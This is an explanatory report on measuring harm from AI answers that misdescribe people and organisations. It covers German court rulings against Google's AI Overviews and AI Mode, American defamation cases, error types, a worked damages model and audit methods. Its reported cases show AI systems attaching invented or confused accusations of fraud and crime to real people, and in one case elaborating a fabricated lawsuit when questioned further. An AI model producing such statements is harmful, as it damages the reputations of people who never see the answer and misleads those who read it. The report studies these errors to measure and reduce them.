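# Measuring harm to people and organisations misdescribed in AI answers to others

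## Who is misdescribed, and how it happens

AI systems sometimes give false answers to questions about people, companies and institutions. A misdescription is a false or misleading statement in such an answer about an identifiable person or organisation. The misdescribed party is that person or organisation, not the user who asked. For example, a patient asks an AI system about a doctor, reads that the doctor has a criminal conviction, and books with someone else. The doctor has no conviction and never hears about the lost patient. Courts have begun to see cases like this, and one of the best documented comes from Munich.

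In January 2026, when users typed the name of a German publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", roughly "scam". Users who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above ordinary search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), it went on to accuse the publisher of, among other things, setting subscription traps, demanding money from customers who had already paid, and frequently changing its name and web address to make itself hard to trace. It ended with advice for victims. The publisher and a subsidiary that issues books and magazines under the name GeraMond took Google to court, arguing that the text had mixed in facts about unrelated firms.

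The Munich regional court largely agreed on 28 May 2026. The judges found that none of the pages linked in the overview connected the publishers with those other firms. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publishers. German courts hold a search engine responsible for ordinary results only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation, because the engine just makes other people's pages findable. But the overview contained claims that appeared on no page, so the judges treated it as Google's own statement and held Google directly liable. Google had argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that the overview made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to check. They issued an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered Google to pay 80% of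 the court costs. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and considers the theory of liability to be what was new.

The court did not clear the publishers of every complaint. Google submitted reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service, and the court refused to ban two of the contested statements. One did not appear in either overview. The publishers had offered no evidence against the other, a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. Because this was an interim proceeding, the judges relied on sworn statements and treated several accusations as untrue because Google had failed to support them. Scoring such an answer for accuracy raises the same problem, since some of it is plainly false, some is opinion, and some has never been checked.

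Google announced an appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson told Reuters the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not about how AI Overviews work in general. Google also stressed to the German broadcaster DW how much it invests in the quality of the overviews.

A second German court ruled on such a case in September. It concerned a doctor who had been a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On 28 August a colleague told him about the results of a search for his name and "Freistellung", the German word for suspension from duties. The answer in Google's AI Mode, a part of the search engine in which an AI writes a full answer, included false claims that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits. These details were about another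 former professor. Because the doctor had in fact just left his post, a reader who knew this would have found the rest easy to believe. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, he wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would do nothing. A lawyer's letter in mid-September also failed. On 24 September the Aachen regional court banned the three versions of the text that he had complained about. The judges remarked that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have learned that the statements were false.

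Law-firm and legal-news sites reported the Aachen order in October, for example in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026). The order openly relies on the Munich reasoning. Companies may also have another legal route. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes an earlier case in which the Frankfurt regional court accepted that false AI text can, under some conditions, count as an obstacle to competition.

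### How an answer comes about

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. It answers a question one word at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next word and picking one. If the model has seen thousands of accurate sentences about a head of state, the likely words are mostly the true ones. But this procedure doesn't involve looking anyone up. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's memorandum on the American lawsuits, says that the model fills the gap where reliable information is missing. The text it adds has the same grammar and confident tone as the rest of the answer.

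Many systems now also search the web. In a trademark dispute about perfume imitations, a Berlin court described how Google's two products do this (LG Berlin II, 2026). The model draws on patterns from its training and on web pages the system has fetched to produce word sequences that probably fit the query. It also follows instructions about how to summarise those pages. The software writes new text for every query.

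An AI Overview shows the user a short text labelled as AI-generated. Link symbols sit beside individual passages, and clicking one opens a box of search results that may be relevant to the passage but do not necessarily support it. Readers will naturally take these links for footnotes. The Munich overview placed its link next to accusations against a company that the linked page never named.

A model that relies only on its training will guess when it knows too little. Fetching web pages reduces the need to guess, but the model can attach what it reads to the wrong name, and the false statement then comes with a source.

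### The ways a misdescription arises

The Munich and Aachen cases are both examples of entity confusion, an error in which facts about one person or organisation are attached to another. In an older American case, Microsoft's Bing search engine confused Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist whose first name differs only in the order of two letters. Bing's summary combined true facts about both men. It introduced the educator, continued with "However", and then attributed the other man's eighteen-year sentence to him. The educator sued in 2023, and Quinn Emanuel recount that the court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling.

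In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term misattribution for cases where a text assigns one entity's attributes, relations or events to another. They derived the category by breaking model-written texts into single facts and counting which kinds of names and figures appeared in the false ones. Numbers and dates had the highest error rates, but people's names also had a notable one.

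Sometimes only one person has the name, and the model gets that person's role in the story wrong. Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who reported on criminal trials for years. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how the chatbot would present his articles. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), it presented him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers, all of them people he had written about. A court report names a defendant, perhaps a victim, a judge and the reporter, and a system that links names to crimes only because they appear close together can easily pick the wrong person. Lawyers, expert witnesses and charities that help victims seem to face the same risk, since their names also appear near other people's crimes.

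AI systems can also invent claims outright, without confusing two people or misreading an article. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling the foundation's money. No such lawsuit against Walters existed. When the journalist asked further questions, ChatGPT added more detail to the story. In other cases of invention, ChatGPT described a Norwegian man as a murderer, and an AI Overview said that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar company in the state.

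Outdated facts are a less obvious cause of misdescription. A model's training data stop at a date called its knowledge cutoff. If an appeal court quashes a conviction after that date, the model has only the conviction to draw on, so it gives an answer that used to be true. In the Walters case, the lawsuit that the journalist asked about came after ChatGPT's cutoff. ChatGPT displayed a warning about this but still produced a summary. A web search can help if someone has published the correction and the search finds it, but this can't be assumed, because old accusations tend to get more coverage than their withdrawal.

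Finally, an AI answer can attribute to someone words they never said or published. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, alleging that ChatGPT made up material and credited it to ANI, including an interview with a political figure that never took place. If the allegation is right, that answer misdescribed both the politician and the agency. The New York Times and other publishers have similarly argued under American trademark law that false attributions of AI-written text damage their names. Such an answer can harm a news organisation without insulting it, because readers think the organisation publishes things that did not happen.

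These categories overlap. The Munich overview was mainly a case of entity confusion, but some of its claims appear to have come from real customer reviews, reworded more harshly. The categories are still worth separating because they need different checks. A checker must know that a second person exists to catch entity confusion, while catching an invented lawsuit requires establishing that something did not happen, which usually takes longer.

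### Which names and which questions are risky

People and organisations with little written about them are at a disadvantage in both kinds of system. If the training text has only a handful of sentences about a local builder, the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about similar names, the same trade or the same town. A web search will turn up few pages about that builder, and the other results will be about other people. Bernklau had a related problem. Plenty of text online had his name on it, but most of it was about crimes.

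Newer models may be better at recognising when they have no information about a subject. Qiu and colleagues gave fourteen models encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that do not exist and asked whether each text was false, allowing "uncertain" as an answer. The stronger models chose "uncertain" more often. This is encouraging, but judging someone else's text is quite different from answering a question about a real person. Recognising unfamiliar subjects also does little for people like Jeffery Battle, because a model trained on a lot of text about Jeffrey Battle would treat the name as familiar.

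The wording of the question also matters. In both German cases, the search already contained the accusation. One paired a company's name with "scam", and the other paired a doctor's name with "suspension". A search engine looks for pages that match both terms. If no page accuses this publisher of running a scam, the nearest matches are pages that accuse some other company, and the model is then given those pages to answer a question about the publisher. A question that presupposes guilt also makes a "yes" more likely, and both of the Munich overviews opened with one. Nobody in these cases measured how often a neutral search would have produced the same claims, so the size of the effect is unknown.

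A false answer to a search for "scam" can do more than confirm suspicions the person already had. In the Munich case, Google's own software offered the word to anyone who typed the company's name, so a customer who only wanted to order a magazine could have reached the accusation with one click. People who are already suspicious are often about to decide whether to buy, so a false "yes" can still lose the company a sale.

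### Why the same question gives different answers

An AI system that misdescribes someone may describe them correctly when asked the same question again. The software usually chooses each word partly by chance, so it sometimes picks a less likely one. An early difference, such as "is known for" instead of "is a publisher of", then affects the rest of the answer. The pages the system fetches may also differ from day to day, and companies constantly revise their systems without telling anyone. The Berlin judges concluded that answers from Google's two AI search functions are not reliably repeatable.

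The Munich judgment shows this happening to a real company. The overview of 20 January 2026 named both the publisher and its subsidiary. When the search was repeated on 26 January, the court recognised only the publisher in the resulting text, which also included a new accusation that the publisher sent invoices based on phone calls that never took place. A search on 10 February, after the publishers' lawyers had written to Google, produced a text much like the earlier ones. Later overviews explicitly told users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, according to the English translation of the judgment from the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Google argued that this improvement was a reason to drop the case. The judges disagreed because, even on Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the old text would return.

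Suppose, for illustration, that a false claim about a company appears in one out of ten answers to a question, and that each answer is an independent draw. If the company asks the question five times, it has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of never seeing the claim. If 10,000 other people ask the same question, about 1,000 of them will read it. A few clean answers are therefore weak evidence that the system describes the company correctly. A single bad answer proves that the system can produce the false claim, but gives almost no information about how often it does.

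### Why the misdescribed party seldom finds out

An AI answer appears on one person's screen, and once that person closes the window, there is usually nothing left for anyone else to look at. If a newspaper prints something false about a company, the company can find the page, show it to a lawyer and estimate how many people bought the paper. People can't find out what a chatbot told a stranger by searching for their own names. They can put the question to the chatbot themselves, but they need to know which system to ask and how to word the question, and they also need some luck. The Aachen doctor would have had to think of searching for his own name together with the word "suspension".

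People usually learn that they have been misdescribed only if someone who knows them reads the answer, doubts it and speaks up. A colleague did this for the doctor, whereas Bernklau found out because he was curious about his own articles. In the Munich case, the publishers' evidence that the overviews had ever appeared consisted largely of e-mails in which one man had sent another a copy, plus a printout of a later results page. Google did not concede that the overviews had appeared, and pleaded that it could not know what its own search page had displayed. Without those e-mails, the case might have ended there. Pfitzer advises saving a screenshot with the search term, date and time, because it is often impossible to produce the proof afterwards.

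Readers who believe the answer cause the harm, and they have no reason to report it. They may not know that an AI wrote it. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's Misinformation Review, cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised that they had. Most customers who believe such an answer say nothing and order elsewhere, and one who says "I read online that you were in trouble with the law" gives the company very little information about where the claim came from.

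Researchers looking for false answers face a similar difficulty. Qiu and colleagues needed tens of thousands of false statements for their test collection, so they planted the errors themselves. They explain that naturally occurring errors are relatively infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label. These researchers had full access to the models and could ask them anything, which is more than a small publisher working to print deadlines can do.

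### What a defamation claim requires

In American law, as Quinn Emanuel summarise it, a plaintiff who sues for defamation must show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about the plaintiff to a third party, that the defendant was at fault to the degree the law requires, and that the statement harmed the plaintiff's reputation. A single reader can be enough for publication. For a private person, fault generally means negligence. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true, a test that is awkward to apply to a program that predicts words. Walters lost his case against OpenAI in May 2025, although nobody disputed that the accusation was false. The Georgia court held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken it as fact, since ChatGPT had displayed warnings and he had the real complaint.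 It also found no fault on OpenAI's part, and Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damages. The publishers and the doctor in Germany had an easier task because they asked for an order to stop, not money, and such an order requires no proof of fault under German law. Neither court had to work out how many people had read the false text or how much harm it had done.

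## Breaking the harm into quantities that can be measured

Anyone who claims compensation for a false answer needs a figure for the loss it caused, which the German courts did not need. Nobody can observe that loss directly, but an analyst can break it into a chain of smaller quantities, estimate each one and multiply them.

A hypothetical kitchen-fitting firm gets 3,000 searches a month, and some of the AI answers people see contain a false claim that the firm takes deposits and disappears.

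| Quantity | Invented value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Searches about the firm each month | 3,000 | 3,000 searches |
| Share that show an AI answer | 0.40 | 1,200 answers |
| Share of those answers with the false claim | 0.15 | 180 false answers |
| Share of their readers who are prospective customers | 0.30 | 54 people |
| Share of those people who would have bought | 0.10 | 5.4 buyers |
| Share of those buyers whom the claim puts off | 0.25 | 1.35 lost sales |
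| Margin per sale | $8,000 | $10,800 a month |

The 180 false answers are the exposure, the number of times a system showed people a given false statement. Uptake is the share of readers who believe the statement and act differently because of it, which is 0.25 among would-be buyers. The $10,800 is a counterfactual loss, the difference between what happened to the firm and what would have happened without the false answers.

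The last row uses margin because a firm that loses a sale also avoids some costs. *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), a manual chapter for American judges, subtracts those costs from the lost revenue. A firm that loses a $25,000 kitchen sale but avoids spending $17,000 on materials and hired labour is $8,000 worse off. The loss is larger if the firm pays its fitters a salary whether they work or not, because it still has to pay them.

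The 1.35 lost sales are an average. If customers decide independently of one another, the firm loses no sale at all in about one month in four, so its owner could easily see nothing wrong in the monthly accounts.

### Finding values for the shares

Published figures for how often a search shows an AI answer differ widely. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and received an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. Queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, and other queries 9.5%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives 18% for a panel of users. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded about 42% among American volunteers on desktop computers. Replacing the example's 0.40 with 13.7% cuts the loss to about $3,700 a month, and using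 64.7% raises it to about $17,500. The firm can get its own figure by searching for its name and counting how often an AI answer appears.

A published average cannot substitute for measuring the share of answers that contain the false claim. Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared them with the cited pages. They found that 4.1% contradicted or conflicted with those pages, and that the text they could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. But these rates don't measure accuracy, because the cited pages can be wrong or leave out true facts. The study also used trending queries, few of which are about local businesses such as a kitchen fitter.

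Each share also has to be measured among the people who remain after the previous step. Suppose 2,400 of the searches are for the firm's name alone, and 600 are questions about whether it is a scam. The plain searches show an AI answer 30% of the time, 5% of those answers contain the false claim, and 20% of the people searching are prospective customers. For the questions, the shares are 80%, 30% and 70%. The overall averages are still 0.40, 0.15 and 0.30, as in the table, but 108 prospective customers now read the false claim instead of 54, and the loss doubles to $21,600. The table's 0.30 was the share of prospective customers among everyone who searched. The formula should use their share among people who read the claim, which here is 0.60. The Munich and Aachen searches both contained an accusation, so this error could matter a lot in practice.

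### How far off the total could be

Suppose the firm knows its search count and its margin, but knows each of the five shares only to within a factor of two. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, express this kind of doubt with an uncertainty factor, u. If u is two, the analyst is 95% sure that the true value lies between half the estimate and twice the estimate. They treat each quantity as log-normal, so its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of ln u / 1.96. They give no formula for choosing u, so the analyst has to use judgement.

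Multiplying quantities adds their logarithms. If the errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add as well, which gives the uncertainty factor of the whole product:

u(total) = exp √[(ln u₁)² + (ln u₂)² + … + (ln u₅)²]

With five factors of two, this comes to 2^√5, or about 4.7, which puts the loss between roughly $2,300 and $51,000 a month. That range is wide, but it would run from $340 to $346,000 if all five estimates could be off by a factor of two in the same direction. One optimistic person guessing all five shares could make an error close to that large, which is a good reason to take them from different sources.

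The $10,800 is the median, so the true loss is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is higher, about $14,800, because the loss can't be less than zero but could be far more than $10,800.

The firm should first measure the share of AI answers that contain the false claim. If that share is close to zero, there is little point in estimating anything else. It is also easy to measure. If the true share is 15% and the answers are independent, 100 answers to the same search are enough to estimate it to within a factor of about 1.6, while 20 answers give an estimate to within a factor of nearly three.

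After that, the money should go to whatever the firm knows least about, which is probably the share of buyers whom the claim puts off. The formula squares each error, so one very uncertain share can outweigh all the rest. If the put-off share is uncertain by a factor of four and the other shares by two, the total is uncertain by a factor of 7.1. Learning one of the other shares exactly would only bring that down to 6.3. Narrowing the put-off share to a factor of two would bring it down to 4.7, though this takes experiments with readers and can't be done by querying the system. (Four times 0.25 is already 100%, so an analyst should also cut off the part of the curve above that.)

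### The choice of counterfactual

Allen and colleagues define damages as the difference between the position the plaintiff would have been in without the harmful act and the plaintiff's actual position. French judicial guidance, *How should economic damage be assessed?* (2024), takes the same principle from a 1954 ruling. The principle doesn't specify what would have happened instead of the harmful act. In one of Allen and colleagues' invented disputes, a copier company has bound its customers to unlawfully long contracts. Its rival calculates damages as if there had been no contracts. The copier company assumes medium-length contracts, which it argues would have been lawful, and arrives at a much lower figure.

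People can disagree in the same way about whether to compare a false AI answer with no answer, a correct answer or ordinary search results. In the kitchen example, 54 prospective customers read the false claim and about four of them buy anyway. The table is based on the assumption that 10% of the 54 would have bought if they had read nothing. If a correct answer mentioning twenty years in business would have raised this to 12%, the loss is about $19,400. If ordinary search results, with an angry review and an article about a similarly named firm, would have lowered it to 9%, the loss is about $6,500. The false answer and the actual sales are the same in all three calculations.

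A correct answer can also be unflattering. An accurate overview that mentioned the real customer complaints about the Munich publishers might also have lost them some orders.

Ordinary search results are the easiest of these comparisons to create. Agarwal and Sen had more than a thousand volunteers install a browser extension, which removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up. On searches that would have shown an overview, removing it raised clicks on ordinary results from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. Without a false overview, then, some searchers who would have stopped there would visit a website instead, perhaps the firm's own. The experiment measured clicks and satisfaction with the search, so it can't show what people would have believed about a company.

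Ordinary search results also mislead people. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compares nine Chinese systems, including search engines, language models and AI Overviews, on yes-or-no questions from real search logs. Accuracy was broadly similar across systems once the researchers excluded undecided answers. All three types did worse on questions whose true answer was no. "Is this firm a scam?" is such a question when the firm is honest. But an error in a list of links may do less damage than the same error in an AI answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on product research in which people using a language-model search tool tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low.

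The right comparison depends on the purpose. In a lawsuit, it is largely a legal question, as Allen and colleagues point out. Someone who wants to know whether AI answers have made things worse overall should compare them with ordinary search, because that is what people would otherwise use. Mengesha and colleagues call the result net harm. For self-driving cars, they would subtract the crashes avoided by replacing human drivers. Reporting the loss under two counterfactuals takes one extra line of arithmetic and lets readers see the choice of comparison, which a single number would hide.

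### Private loss and social loss

If the put-off customer hires another kitchen fitter, that fitter gains a sale. Posner (2006), in *Common-Law Economic Torts*, gives the example of a crane that falls on a pavement and blocks the entrance to a shop. The shop loses several days' profit, but its customers buy from other shops instead. Posner calls the shop's loss a private cost. Society as a whole loses only to the extent that the other shops gain less than the blocked shop loses, for instance because they must hire extra staff. Posner leaves harm to business reputation out of his definition of economic torts, but the same calculation applies when that harm diverts a sale.

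If rivals pick up 80% of the kitchen firm's lost sales and earn $7,000 on each, they gain about $7,600 of the $10,800, leaving a net loss to businesses of about $3,200. Customers also lose, because some end up with a fitter they like less and others put off buying a kitchen. A full estimate of the social loss would have to include customers' losses too.

Bussani, Palmer and Parisi argue in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss* that tort law should compensate an economic loss only as far as it corresponds to a loss for society. On that view, the kitchen firm could recover only a fraction of its $10,800, because a competitor's gain offsets the rest. Allen and colleagues' definition of damages does not deduct the competitor's gain, which does nothing to reduce the firm's own loss.

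The private loss also matters because the AI company doesn't bear it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who don't use their products. They compare this harm to a faulty brake injuring a pedestrian, who didn't buy the car. The pressure on the company is even weaker when the harm comes from a false answer, because a user who believes the answer has no reason to complain.

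The amount an AI company should pay may differ from what the misdescribed party lost. *Optimal Liability for Libel* (Bar-Gill and Hamdani, 2002) models a newspaper that must decide how much to spend on checking a story and then whether to print it. The newspaper can't collect the full value of a true story, because other papers repeat it and the public benefits without paying, so it spends too little on checking. In the model, no single level of damages leads to the best decision at both steps. Where checking is worthwhile, the model sets damages equal to the public's benefit from a true story, not the victim's harm. Setting a penalty therefore requires deciding its purpose as well as estimating the loss.

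### Losses too small to sue over

A firm that loses $10,800 a month might hire a lawyer. Suppose instead that 4,000 small firms typically lose $150 a month each, or $1,800 a year. Hardly any would find a lawsuit worthwhile, but together they lose $7.2 million a year if $150 is the average loss. If $150 is instead the median, and losses vary between firms as widely as the range calculated above, the average is about $205 a month and the total is nearly $10 million a year.

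Posner defends leaving small, scattered losses with the victims. Each victim bears a little, which works like a rough form of insurance, and nobody has to pay for litigation. He also doubts that class actions help much when a court must assess each member's loss separately because the amounts differ. But part of his argument is that a business knows its own customers and can take precautions or buy insurance, and the kitchen firm can't take precautions against an answer it never sees. A falling crane also hits its victims at random, whereas a firm that shares its name with a fraudster may lose customers to misdescription every month.

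Adding up losses across firms can count the same money twice. If the kitchen firm reports its lost revenue and its cabinet supplier reports a lost sale, the price of the cabinets appears in both figures. Counting each firm's lost margin instead avoids this.

### Writing a question that someone can answer

A total of this kind requires a count of cases, and a count means little until someone defines what belongs in it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the raw number of reported AI incidents mixes how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. Their remedy, called SORT, starts with a question of the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the countable event and T the period.

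The analyst then estimates harm and opportunities for harm separately. (Mengesha and colleagues call the opportunities "exposure", which is wider than the number of times people saw a false statement.) In their main example, they estimated how many American conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm contained a response that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The number rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to a third. Even with a change this large, their method gave only 58.6% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, using uncertainty factors of two for harm and 1.5 for opportunities.

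Evidence falls into four tiers. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. At Tier 2 the analyst combines partial sources, and at Tier 3 experts suggest a plausible range. At Tier 4 the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts' range covers more than two orders of magnitude or they can't agree. The weakest estimate determines the confidence in the whole result.

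A SORT question about misdescription could read: among AI Overviews shown in Germany (S) for searches that name a company with fewer than 50 employees (O), how many contain a false claim that the company committed fraud or another crime (R) per calendar quarter (T)? This question counts answers, so one company misdescribed a thousand times adds a thousand to the total. Making companies the subject would count that company once, which suits a regulator who wants to know how many firms need help.

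Google could count the overviews from its own records, which would be Tier 1 evidence, though someone would still have to check the claims. Outsiders would have to rely on Tier 2 evidence, combining search-volume estimates with an audit, in which they check the answers to a planned set of queries against the truth. Estimating lost sales as well as false claims requires the remaining shares from the kitchen example, and the uncertainty grows quickly as these are added. If an analyst knows each of the five shares only to within a factor of 2.8, the 95% range for the loss covers two orders of magnitude. Under the rule of Mengesha and colleagues, an analyst with a range that wide would publish the exposure and leave the dollar figure blank.

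## Audits of what AI systems say about named people and organisations

An audit has several steps, from choosing the queries to grading the errors. Xu and colleagues, whose figures for AI Overviews appeared in the kitchen example, carried out most of these steps on a large scale. They did not set out to study named people, which matters at almost every step.

### Where the queries come from

An audit draws its queries or names from a list, called the sampling frame, and its results hold only for what is on that list. Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, a public page that shows which searches are popular or rising. Their software exported the trending US queries in 19 topic categories every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Of the 55,393 queries, 51.4% were about sport, 14.9% about entertainment, and only 6.1% about business and finance.

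A search trends only when many people suddenly look for the same thing. A kitchen-fitting firm with 3,000 searches a month will hardly ever trend, and a private person will do so mainly after appearing in the news. Even some everyday subjects rarely trend. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, note that baby care and pregnancy appear in only 0.05% of the episodes in an archive of Google trends. They took their queries instead from a log of 10.4 million distinct Bing searches, which covers much rarer questions. But the log's publishers had removed personal information and infrequent queries to protect privacy, so any audit based on it also leaves out private people.

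The choice of queries can change even a basic result, such as how often Google shows an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues received one for 13.7% of their queries. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, received one for 67% of their American queries in 2025, a year earlier. They took their queries from nine collections of real searches, including one of questions in ordinary language. Google may have changed its rules for showing AI Overviews between the two studies, but the different queries probably explain most of the gap.

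An audit of what AI systems tell people about each other should therefore start from a list of names. A company register, a medical board's list of licensed doctors or a bar association's directory would work, because each includes obscure names as well as famous ones.

### Wording the questions

Anyone auditing a search engine has to decide what a person looking up a name would type. In the trending sample, an AI Overview appeared for only 3.4% of two-word queries (most personal names are two words), compared with 58.1% of queries of six or more words. It appeared for 55.5% of questions beginning with "is" and 47.9% of those beginning with "who". Two-word trending queries may well be unlike searches for a dentist, so the 3.4% might not apply to those searches. Still, "Is this company a scam?" seems far more likely to bring up an AI answer than the company's name alone. Aral and colleagues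 found a similar pattern worldwide in 2025, with AI answering 60% of questions, 37% of statements, and 12% of navigational searches, in which the user just wants to reach a particular site.

How often AI answers appear also depends on the user's location. Aral and colleagues received them for 55% to 70% of queries in most of the countries where they appeared, but for only 7.4% in Iceland and none in France. Xu and colleagues ran their audit from a server in Virginia, so their results are for American users.

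The evidence is less clear on how much a question's wording changes the content of the answer. Varga (2026), in *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, put questions about 100 Hungarian companies to two language models and checked whether the sources they cited existed. The models invented 56.8% of their sources for questions about regulation and 37.6% for plainly factual ones. This is a small study by one consultant, and an invented source is not the same as a false claim about a company. Hu and colleagues compared positive, neutral and negative questions about pregnancy and baby care, and found that AI Overviews did not lean towards a question's slant once its topic and type were held constant. That may not hold for a loaded question about an obscure publisher, as in the Munich case, because the web has far fewer relevant pages on such a publisher than on what pregnant women can eat.

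The safest approach is to ask about every name using the same set of questions, some neutral and some containing an accusation, and to report the results for the two kinds separately. An average across both kinds means little unless the auditor knows how often real users ask each.

### Capturing the live product

Many researchers query a model through its programming interface, which is cheaper than using the product. But this method can leave out the web search, hidden instructions and page layout that a user gets. Xu and colleagues had their software open Google in a real Chrome browser with no history or cookies. It typed each query letter by letter, with random pauses to avoid looking automated, and clicked "Show more" to open the whole AI overview. It saved the text, the links and the linked passages for 7,583 overviews.

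The blank browser makes the answers comparable, but real users have search histories, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how much these affect an overview.

Timing caused them more trouble, because their software often downloaded the cited pages hours or days after it had saved the overview. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims appeared to have support. Most of those queries were about the weather, and the forecast pages had changed in the meantime, so Google may have reported the forecast correctly. The same problem can affect claims about a person if a newspaper corrects an article between the answer and the check, so an auditor should save the answer and the cited page together and record the time.

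### Splitting answers into claims and checking them

An overview usually mixes true and false statements, so an auditor has to split it into separate claims before checking it. Xu and colleagues had a language model give each fact its own sentence and replace pronouns with names. In the Bing summary about Jeffery Battle, for instance, "he" would become "Jeffery Battle", and the sentence about the prison term would then be plainly false. The overviews averaged about 13 claims each.

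Two people then checked how the model had split 100 overviews into claims. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had skipped 273 facts, about one in six. These omissions barely affect an average if the missing facts resemble the others. But auditors looking for one rare accusation could miss a sixth of the cases.

In the next step, the model compared every claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

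| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A direct statement of the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Statements that conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels together make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews, while fewer than half of the claims did in 2.7%.

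The human checkers also reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The model had been too lenient in the other two. The checkers agreed with all 20 "incorrect" verdicts, but a model whose "incorrect" verdicts were right only 86% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 about once in 20 tries.

A larger doubt arises because the researchers did not download posts from social media sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, so claims that rested on those posts looked unsupported. About 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the missing posts supported all those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

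### Why unsupported does not mean false

Following earlier research, Varga calls a claim faithful if it matches the source the system retrieved, and correct if it matches the facts. The accusations against the Munich publishers were neither faithful nor correct. A forecast with an outdated link can be correct but look unfaithful. An overview that reports a conviction from an old newspaper article is faithful but incorrect if an appeal court has since quashed the conviction.

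The share of false claims in the sample could therefore be higher or lower than 11.0%. Checking whether an AI system misdescribes people requires ground truth that doesn't depend on the links, such as court files, company registers and licensing records. Searching these records is slow, and some audits instead ask the people described to check the answers.

An auditor can sometimes detect an error by comparing two answers. Hu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with featured snippets, the short extracts from a single web page that Google displays in a box. When both appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. If one answer describes a doctor as suspended and another describes him as practising, the auditor knows that one of them is wrong without checking a register. The method misses errors that both answers share, and the two boxes appeared together for only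 22% of the queries. Repeating the same query would give an auditor more pairs to compare.

### Grading the damage

Counting false claims gives a wrong founding year the same weight as an invented fraud conviction. OpenAI separated minor from major errors when it tested four models on real ChatGPT conversations, and reported the results in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The share of incorrect claims ranged from 4.5% to 12.9%, and the share of answers with at least one major incorrect claim from 4.8% to 22.0%. But a major error could be about any subject, so these figures don't isolate errors about named people or organisations.

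An auditor could grade errors about named people and organisations on a scale that runs from trivial mistakes, through criticism of someone's work, to accusations of crime or professional misconduct. A separate grade could cover effects beyond reputation, such as the likely response of customers or employers. For example, an answer that wrongly describes a restaurant as permanently closed accuses nobody but may put off every customer who reads it.

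Grading claims for potential harm before checking their accuracy saves money, because the auditor can then research only the claims that graders think would do serious damage if false. It also prevents the graders from being swayed by knowing which claims turned out to be wrong.

Two people should grade each claim independently, and simple agreement between them is a poor test. If both mark a random 2% of claims as serious, they will agree 96% of the time, almost always because both chose "not serious". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

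κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

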